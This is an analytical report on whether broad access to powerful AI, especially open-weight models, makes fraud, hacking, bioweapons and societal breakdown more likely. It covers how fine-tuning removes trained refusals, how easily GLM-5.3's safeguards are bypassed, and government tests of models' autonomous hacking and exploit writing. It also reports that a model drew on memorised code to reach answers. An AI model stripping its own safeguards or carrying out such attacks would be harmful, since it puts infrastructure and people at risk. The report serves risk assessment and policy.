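# Does widespread access to advanced AI make societal disorder more likely?

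## What is being claimed, and what would count as disorder?

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text and computer code, producing images and speech, and answering expert questions in science. By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that governments initiated at a summit in 2023. Because the same abilities are useful to students, hospitals and swindlers, researchers, companies and governments disagree about how widely to share the most capable systems. Part of that disagreement is about public order, specifically whether giving everyone access to powerful AI would increase fraud, hacking, biological attacks and fake content so much that societies could no longer cope. This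 worry is about harm that people do with AI, which is a separate question from whether AI systems might act against their own users.

### Harris's argument

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the harms of social media and AI. *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025), the edited text of his April 2025 TED talk, describes two directions AI's power could take. "Let It Rip" means releasing AI openly, deregulating it and spreading it quickly throughout society, so that any 16-year-old can download the latest models and every developing country can have one in its own language. "Lock It Down" means leaving AI to a few trusted companies or states, which Harris thinks would concentrate power and lead to dystopia.

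Harris grants that the first course has large benefits, but argues that the power it gives people is "not bound with responsibility". Harris calls the result chaos, which consists of four harms. Deepfakes (AI-made recordings of people saying or doing things they never did) and other machine-made content flood public debate. Fraud rises steeply. Hackers become more able to attack critical infrastructure. People with bad intentions do dangerous new things with biology.

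Harris gives each harm one sentence, without figures or cases, and doesn't explain why police, banks or health services would fail to keep up. Harris relies mostly on an analogy with social media, saying that people looked at what the technology made possible and ignored what its business model made probable. The analogy fits the conduct of AI companies fairly well, but it fits the four harms less well because those depend on what criminals can do with a tool and how well everyone else can defend against them.

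The wording also differs between the talk as delivered and the edited text. In the transcript of the talk, *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation*, Harris (2025) named only three of the harms, leaving out fraud, and called chaos "one of the probable outcomes" of decentralising AI. The edited text calls it *the* probable outcome. Harris also described chaos on stage as an "endgame attractor". In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system settles into and returns to after small disturbances, so the phrase implies much more than a rise in crime.

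On the podcast The Great Simplification (March 2026), Harris added that the harms of AI can undermine its benefits, but the benefits cannot prevent the harms. Harris gave the example of an AI that cures cancer but does nothing to stop another AI from escaping control. This asymmetry is much weaker when people misuse AI. For example, a program that finds security holes in software can prevent harm by helping the software's owner close them.

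Aza Raskin, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology with Harris, shares the worry. In *The race no one can win*, on the Masters of Scale podcast, he said the world is caught between "catastrophes everywhere" and "surveillance states everywhere", and gave hacking and engineered disease as examples of the catastrophes. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, doubted in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that human institutions are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. According to Gizmodo, he also recalls in that essay the Aum Shinrikyo religious movement's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway and warns of a "genius in everyone's pocket".

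### Models, weights and two kinds of access

An AI model is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It stores what it has learned in its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights afterward costs almost nothing.

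With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights private. People can use the model only through the developer's service, so the developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and cut off access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and change them. People often call these models "open source", but the term is loose because most of their developers don't release the training data and code.

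Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Developers usually combine several. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts and ban offenders. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that few of these remain effective once the weights are public. Filters are separate from the model, so anyone who runs it can leave them off. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can remove them, and users have already produced thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled this way. Monitoring and bans need a central service, which a downloaded model does not have.

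An open-weight release also cannot be undone. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which Casper and colleagues put at over 3 million downloads a month from a single hosting site. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this irreversibility as a defining feature of the problem, since a developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases models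 openly, so it was not written by opponents of open release.

"Everyone has access" can therefore describe two different situations. In the first, hundreds of millions of people can use a closed model while its developer monitors use and intervenes, though attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. In the second, everyone can download the weights and nobody monitors their use. Harris's "Let It Rip" is mainly the second. Even then, many people who can download the largest open-weight models can't easily run them, because they need expensive computers and technical skill. Tse and colleagues conclude that openly releasing the most capable models at a given time would mostly risk helping malicious people who are well resourced. Harris's 16-year-old could download such a model and still have trouble running it, unless someone else offered it as a cheap service.

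### What "responsibility" could mean

The argument turns on a word that Harris never defines. At least four readings are available, and they lead to different policies.

One is legal liability. Harris proposes product liability for AI developers, reasoning that a company will release safer models if it must pay for certain harms. This works best where one company controls the product. An open-weight model may pass between many people or organizations, often in several countries, and Bengio and colleagues note that it is unclear who should be held responsible for the harm when someone modifies the model for a bad purpose.

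Responsibility could also mean monitoring, meaning that somebody can see what users do and stop them. On this reading, open-weight models lack responsibility by design, and the only open question is whether chaos follows.

Harris also speaks of wisdom and restraint, and on the podcast he describes power that exceeds both. That puts the responsibility on users. Skill and good sense would prevent a lot of careless harm. But they would do little about fraudsters or terrorists, who don't want to show restraint, and the four harms come mostly from such people.

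The remaining possibility is that responsibility belongs to society as a whole and takes the form of public defences, such as laboratories that screen orders for synthetic DNA, hospitals that can restore their computers after an attack, and citizens who know that a familiar voice on the telephone may be fake. Bengio and colleagues call this resilience, the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, and judge current efforts uneven and largely untested. This reading matters most for the argument because it allows wide access and responsibility to exist together, since a country could let anyone download powerful models and still be well defended.

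### Five steps from access to breakdown

Between a download and the collapse of a society lie several events, and the argument needs all of them.

1. **Capabilities spread.** Diffusion, the passage of a capability from the few who first have it to the many, has to put dangerous abilities into many hands. It could stall if the best models stay too expensive to run or if developers stop releasing weights.
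2. **Some people misuse them.** Fraud has never lacked recruits. Mass killing attracts very few, and those few may be missing materials, patience or practical skill that a model cannot supply.
3. **Attack beats defence.** The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to do harm compared with preventing or limiting it, given what both sides can use. If defenders gain as much from the new tools as attackers do, the argument stops here.
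4. **Harm outruns repair.** Attackers can win often and a society can still cope, provided that banks refund victims and engineers restore systems faster than new damage arrives.
5. **Order fails.** The damage has to stop institutions from working. Many states have kept their courts and tax offices open through wars and epidemics.

Each step can fail while the others hold, and which one fails probably depends on the type of harm. For fraud, the second step easily holds and the fifth looks weakest. Engineered epidemics are nearly the reverse, because few people would try to cause one but a successful attempt could do enormous damage. Even good evidence about fraud is therefore of little use in judging the risk of engineered epidemics.

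A chain of plausible steps can also lead to an improbable conclusion. If each of five steps had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This weakens a prediction of breakdown more than it weakens the claim that wide access makes breakdown *more likely*, which would be true even if the chance rose only from one in a thousand to one in two hundred.

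Research on AI risk has made the most progress on the early steps. To estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from an open release, Tse and colleagues look at where the model runs, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do and how resilient the surrounding society is. They leave out systemic risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes these worse than closed release does. In this literature, "systemic" usually refers to changes in how people and institutions behave as AI becomes widely used. The omission therefore leaves open whether a wave of deliberate attacks could bring institutions down, but it does mean that the framework offers little help with the last step.

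### Levels of disorder

In this report, disorder means a lasting loss of a society's ability to keep people safe, enforce agreements and run basic services. Much of what people fear from AI is less severe than that.

The mildest outcome is **more crime and nuisance**. Scam calls double, more firms pay ransoms, insurance costs more and people stop trusting video. Some victims lose everything, but the police, the courts and the banks keep working.

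**Local or temporary disorder** is worse, and means that a city, a region or a whole service such as payments stops working properly for a while. Natural disasters give some idea of how this can happen. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work. Because one failure can delay recovery from another, an attack on a single system can cost more than repairing that system.

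**Breakdown** is disorder so deep and wide that institutions stop working and do not soon recover.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives a numerical threshold for the most extreme disorder. It defines "civilizational devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. With some 8 billion people alive, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion deaths. Bostrom uses the threshold to state his hypothesis that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless states gained extraordinary powers to prevent it. He deliberately chose a harm that falls short of extinction but is bad enough that even people who distrust surveillance or world government might accept them to avoid it.

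That is a very high threshold for disorder. A medium-sized country could lose its police, courts and currency without bringing global deaths or output close to it. Deaths and output are also imprecise measures of order, since a government may keep control through a terrible epidemic but lose it in a financial panic that kills very few people.

It is hard to say where Harris's chaos belongs on this scale. An "endgame attractor" sounds like breakdown, but the steps Harris recommends for avoiding chaos are product liability and limits on manipulative AI companions for children, which would be strangely modest precautions against the collapse of a society. Someone can agree that AI will bring more scams without accepting any claim about breakdown.

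### More likely than what?

"More likely" needs a comparison, and people in this debate often don't state theirs. If the comparison is with a world without advanced AI, the question becomes whether AI is dangerous at all. It is more useful to compare with a world where fewer people have access to the same technology, or where it arrives later or with better defences.

**Uplift** is how much better someone does at a harmful task with AI than with the other means they already have. To take a harmless example, a beginner can already learn to make bread from books and videos. If a chatbot helps the beginner make a decent loaf on the second attempt instead of the fifth, the uplift is three fewer attempts. A professional baker gets almost none. A model that correctly answers a dangerous question therefore doesn't necessarily provide uplift, because the answer may already be in a library and the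 hard part may be the hands-on work. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Failing to rule out uplift is a reason for caution, but it is a weaker finding than measuring it.

**Marginal risk** is the risk that a release or form of access adds to what would exist without it. If nine shops in a town already sell crowbars, burglars gain very little when a tenth starts to, even though crowbars are useful for breaking into houses. They gain a lot if the tenth shop is the first to sell a device that silently opens any lock. An open-weight model likewise adds little risk if it does no more than models already available for download. It may add a great deal if it gives people unmonitored use of a capability that was previously available only under a developer's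 monitoring. Marginal risk can also be negative, if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

Bengio and colleagues point out a weakness of marginal risk, which is that small increases can compound. Suppose each of ten releases raises the yearly chance of some disaster by 5 per cent over the previous release. Each looks acceptable compared with the one before, but after the tenth the chance is 63 per cent higher than at the start. A developer who compares each new model only with the last one released will miss the total increase, so a fair test also needs a fixed starting point.

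## How quickly do advanced capabilities reach everyone, and can the spread be reversed?

Recent open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by roughly four to seven months in hacking, the dangerous skill that researchers have measured most closely. Nobody can recall a model's weights after release. Good evidence therefore supports the first step of the argument, that capabilities spread, although many people who can download a model can't run it.

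### How capabilities spread

Advanced capabilities spread most gradually through falling costs. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report, for example, that training a program to sort photographs into categories with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips improved, doubling computing power per dollar about every two years, and because researchers found methods that needed less computation.

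Training methods spread when developers publish them. The Chinese company Z.ai, for instance, described part of how it trained its GLM-5.3 model. It used AI agents to build practice tasks and a separate agent to grade the attempts, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Competitors can try the same approach without paying for the failed experiments that came before it.

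In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Closed models can be distilled because anyone who can use them can save their outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve its own Kimi K3.

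People disagree about how much of a model's ability a distilled copy inherits. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) quotes an April 2026 White House memorandum stating that distilled models fall short of the original's full performance. Lebovic replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. The Decoder suggests that distillation might transfer hacking ability poorly because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a copier would collect few examples. If so, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones, but they can't slow a developer that trains the skill directly, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

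Releasing weights bypasses all of this because users get a finished model, which other developers can also build on. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by training GLM-5.2 further, and in the company's own tests the score for turning software flaws into working attacks rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. GLM-5.2 was already free to download and modify, so another group with enough skill and computing power might have made a similar improvement. A risk assessment that covers only what a model can do at release would miss such improvements.

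### Why the leaders can stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues describe the spread with a simple model. Let *i* be the money a developer invests in computing power, *f_h* the amount of computation that this money buys, and *f_a* the performance that a given amount of computation yields. Performance is then

*p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*)).

Better chips raise *f_h* and better methods raise *f_a*, so a given level of performance costs less each year and more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the **access effect**. A given amount of money also buys more performance each year, which they call the **performance effect**, and the leaders gain from that too.

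Suppose that a developer spending $10 million gets a score of 40 and one spending $100 million gets 50. A few years later, the same spending gets them 50 and 60. The smaller developer now has the capability that only the larger one had before, but the gap between them is unchanged. In practice, the largest investors have also raised their spending faster than others, which widens the gap.

In this account, dangerous capabilities appear first at a few rich companies and reach everyone else later. In the meantime, those companies' models can help defenders, for example by finding security holes before weaker models can exploit them. But Pilz and colleagues warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may have such a large advantage that even a superior model is not enough to defend against them.

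Whether followers ever catch up depends partly on how performance is measured. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare a developer on a fixed budget with one whose spending grows exponentially. They prove that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap between the two shrinks to zero, because both approach the limit, though the richer developer gets there sooner. Without a limit, the gap generally closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log *C*, where *C* is the computation used in training, and hardly anything people care about grows that slowly.

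Two models can therefore score almost the same on one measure and very differently on another. If one gets 99.9 per cent of steps right and the other 99 per cent, they differ by less than a point, but in a 100-step task where any mistake means failure, the first succeeds about 90 per cent of the time and the second about 37 per cent. For misuse, this suggests that an ability with a natural ceiling, such as imitating a voice well enough to fool a relative, will reach nearly everyone in full. But breaking into well-defended networks has no obvious ceiling, because the defences can also improve.

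### Measuring the lag

The most detailed measurement so far comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for older closed models that performed equally well.

It began with 70 narrow tasks testing skills such as finding flaws in software and breaking codes. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four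 months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran a simulated attack called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to an imaginary company's network, which has about 20 computers in four sections, and has to complete 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

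AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models trail by four to seven months. That estimate fits GLM-5.2 well but understates V4-Pro's lag, at least on long attacks. The lag had been six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts would help little if every run stalled at the same obstacle, but they would help a great deal if the model succeeded occasionally.

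AISI gives several reasons for caution. It did not tune its setup to the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may be bad at sticking to a long plan. The results don't carry over to other abilities, such as biology. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. The study therefore can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

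The lag gives defenders **preparation time**, the months between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open-weight one. During those months, defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses before attackers get similar tools that lack the same safeguards. Defenders can't spend all of that time looking, because someone has to give them access, programmers have to fix the weaknesses they find, and the owners of the affected computers have to install the fixes.

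The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reached a similar estimate with its own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, which implies a lag of four months, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall, which implies a lag of six months.

In CAISI's results, the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 also depends heavily on the test. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can train models on public tests, deliberately or by accident, because the problems and solutions circulate online. Estimates based on public tests therefore probably understate how far open-weight models trail the leading ones.

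There is less evidence outside hacking and programming. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks too. The model refused none of SaferAI's tasks, including biological ones that could be used for harm.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it together between those dates. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Only four publicly released closed models had done so before, and the two most reliable of them succeeded six and seven times out of ten. An attacker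 may need only one success, though a real company might notice the failed attempts.

K3 did worse on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a computer, for 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any code on the target. K3 wrote none of these, while the best closed models wrote them for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The agencies had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, so the gap between K3 and what the public can get from those models is smaller than the gap in this test.

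*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested, based on K3's results, that "the alarm may exceed the threat", but later tests of GLM-5.3 itself weakened the support for this view.

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. The company had trained the model to find software flaws, and the model's skill at exploiting them grew faster than expected. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai planned two weeks of safety testing and gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia had earlier written a risk framework with Z.ai, so it was not a neutral judge.

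The GLM-5.3 weights came out on 28 August under a licence that adds little control. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that the licence requires a safety review only from organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model to others as a service.

A month later Anthropic published its own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in four, Mythos Preview in six and GLM-5.2 in none. Anthropic regards the rise from zero as crossing a threshold, although four successes are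 a small number on which to base that conclusion.

Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, but never past those of the Claude models they tested. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it gains if customers and governments accept this comparison. It did acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

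Anthropic estimates that defenders had less than five months to prepare for this capability, from Mythos Preview in April to the GLM-5.3 weights in late August. Z.ai's delay lengthened that period by roughly a tenth. Selected security teams used some of that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given them.

Other testers place GLM-5.3 further behind. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated attacks. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about eight months before the GLM-5.3 weights.

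Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in well-known programs. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on code memorised in training, as closed models also do. Some of the high scores therefore reflect familiarity with particular programs, which would not help an attacker against a company's private software.

### Is the gap closing?

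Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index and uses it to compare open-weight and closed models. It has also built an index for hacking, which Barry used to assess GLM-5.3's hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Tester and date | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
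| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, but the figures overall show no steady trend. The gap widened slightly on Epoch AI's general measure, and Barry's later estimate for hacking is at the upper end of AISI's. The testers use different tasks, so differences of a month or two between their estimates mean little. The estimates also depend on when they are made, because the gap grows whenever a closed model jumps ahead and shrinks when an open-weight model follows. The evidence for 2026 suggests a gap of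 between four and eight months in hacking.

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, so they leave out the time a company keeps a stronger model to itself. If the leading developers keep their best models private for longer, the measured gap could shrink while the real one grows. Defenders would benefit from the longer delay only if the developers let them use those models.

### From download to use

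The best open-weight models are very large. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. It needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory to run, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), while a graphics card for a home computer typically has between 8 and 32 gigabytes. Even the 217-gigabyte minimum requires heavy compression, since storing each parameter in a single byte would take about 750 gigabytes. Kimi K3 is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on servers with specialised data-centre chips.

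People who can't run an open-weight model themselves can often rent access cheaply from a company that hosts it. The host can watch for misuse and ban customers, which restores some of the control lost when the weights were released. But an attacker can look for a less careful host, or rent servers and run the model on them.

The hardware needed for a given level of capability also falls over time. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year. If that still holds, Harris's 16-year-old should be able to run something like today's best models at home by late 2027.

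High test scores are relevant to success against real targets but don't guarantee it, because real targets have defenders and alarms. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox is widely used and carefully maintained, so this is stronger evidence of practical ability than success on a simulated network.

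### What remains possible after release

Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Z.ai can release a successor with stronger safeguards, but it can't make anyone switch to it.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded in June that it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking tools from people with bad intentions. This is right for capabilities already in public weights, but it was too sweeping for those of Mythos Preview, which no open-weight model had yet matched. Defenders still had about two months before GLM-5.3 arrived, a delay that is useful if they act on it.

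Future releases are easier to influence than past ones because few companies make them. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek produced the strongest open-weight models of 2026. If all three kept their next models closed, the lag would lengthen for a while. But the access effect would continue to make such models cheaper to train, and eventually another developer could afford to train one and release its weights.

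## When does a tool that everyone has help attackers more than defenders?

Once a model's weights are public, attackers and defenders can use the same tool. Whether more harm follows depends on the offence-defence balance, which varies by type of attack and can reverse as the tool improves. Software is the clearest case. A moderately good tool for finding flaws tends to help attackers, while an excellent one can help defenders, provided that people install the fixes.

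### An idea from the study of war

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the theory of the offence-defence balance in 1978 to explain why countries that want only safety sometimes end up at war. If attacking is easier than defending, a country has reason to strike first, and each side's weapons alarm the other. Countries can protect themselves without frightening each other as much if defending is easier.

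Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that Jervis described the ease of attack both by how much each side gets for what it spends and by how much it gains by moving first. Later writers mostly focused on spending. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3 to 1 and favours the defender. Glaser and Kaufmann were answering critics who said that offense-defense theory had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure the balance.

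Those objections are harder to answer for computers than for armies. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that estimates of what a hacking operation costs differ by a factor of a million. Other possible measures include the damage that attacks do and the inconvenience of guarding against them, such as remembering thirty passwords, and the answer may depend on which measure is used. Lohn collects nine arguments that hacking favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Two of them, that attackers need only one success and that attackers must get through all the defences, sound like opposites, but each is true of some systems. Lohn concludes that hacking is too varied for a single answer about whom AI will help.

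Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, doubts that technology determines whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Slayton points out that both sides need nearly the same skills, since one of the best ways to protect a computer system is to attack it yourself and find its weaknesses. Slayton thinks attackers seem to have the advantage mainly because their goals are simpler and many defenders manage their systems badly.

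Slayton's main evidence is Stuxnet, an American and Israeli operation that sabotaged machinery at an Iranian nuclear site. It probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. Breaking into the computers was easier than learning how the machinery worked, since engineers tend to pass that knowledge on to each other without writing it down. But in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, the article behind the shorter brief, Slayton argues that any measure must include what an operation is worth to each side as well as what it costs. Both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at far more than Stuxnet cost them, so a determined attacker might well pay for such an operation again.

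Before AI could do much of this work, Slayton found that skilled labour made up most of the cost for both attackers and defenders. A model that supplies skilled labour cheaply should therefore help both, though it should help a well-run defender more than a badly run one. It should also lower the cost of stealing data more than the cost of wrecking a power station, because wrecking a power station depends more on knowledge that nobody has written down, which a model can't easily supply.

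A defensive technology can also have unwelcome effects elsewhere. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* imagines a country that builds impenetrable walls against one neighbour. A second neighbour has a biological weapon but has never dared to use it, because the disease would spread back across the border. The walls would contain the disease, so the second neighbour can now use the weapon. The story is contrived, but milder versions are plausible. If large banks become harder to rob, for instance, thieves may turn to small ones.

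### When both sides improve together

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the balance between attackers and defenders often changes when both double their efforts. Under a definition like the 3-to-1 ratio, it should stay the same, because $6 million of attack would overcome $2 million of defence just as $3 million overcomes $1 million.

Their simplest example is a border wall. A wall along half the border does little good because an invader can go through the gap, but doubling its length closes the gap and so far more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line, a chain of forts along part of its eastern border, did not cover the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of that gap in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have done better.

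Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users do not. Let *N* be the number of flaws in a system, *A* the attacker's effort and *D* the defender's effort, with effort measured so that one unit finds one flaw on average. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect is

*S* = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

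The expected number of zero-days is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. If there are 10 flaws and each side spends one unit of effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. With five units each, the number rises to 2.5, and with ten units each, it falls to zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern **offensive-then-defensive scaling**.

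When attackers and defenders each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can use almost every flaw they find. As both sides improve, defenders find most of the flaws that attackers find, and eventually no flaws are left.

This pattern appears whenever four conditions hold: (1) an attack on a fully defended point fails; (2) defenders can fully defend every point with enough effort; (3) when defenders make less effort, attackers can find thinly defended points; and (4) the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

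Missiles probably don't meet the second condition, since a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target, and each missile that gets past has a 50 per cent chance of hitting the ship. If the attacker fires 10 missiles and the ship fires 10 interceptors, one missile hits on average. If they fire 100 each, 10 hit on average, so matching the attacker's numbers never starts to favour the ship, however many both sides fire.

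### An illustration with 100 flaws

To illustrate the software model, suppose a system has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders have the same tool, and each side finds each flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other. Defenders fix the flaws they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which number 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) on average.

If owners install only 80 per cent of the fixes, the number of usable flaws on a typical computer becomes 100 × *p* × (1 − 0.8*p*).

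| Chance of finding each flaw (*p*) | Usable flaws if owners install every fix | Usable flaws if owners install 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 21 |

If every owner installs fixes, a nearly perfect flaw-finding tool leaves attackers with almost no usable flaws, but if only 80 per cent do, the same tool leaves attackers with more than twice as many as when both sides had poor tools. The difference comes entirely from owners who do not install fixes, and a better flaw-finding tool does not make them more likely to do so.

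In the illustration, the risk also depends on how many flaws an attacker needs. At *p* = 0.99 with every fix installed, attackers have one usable flaw on average and about a 63 per cent chance of having at least one. If any single flaw lets them in, the system is still unsafe. If they need four, as Stuxnet did for the Windows operating system, their chance of having enough drops to about 2 per cent. Defenders can therefore gain a lot by arranging their systems so that attackers always need more than one flaw to get in.

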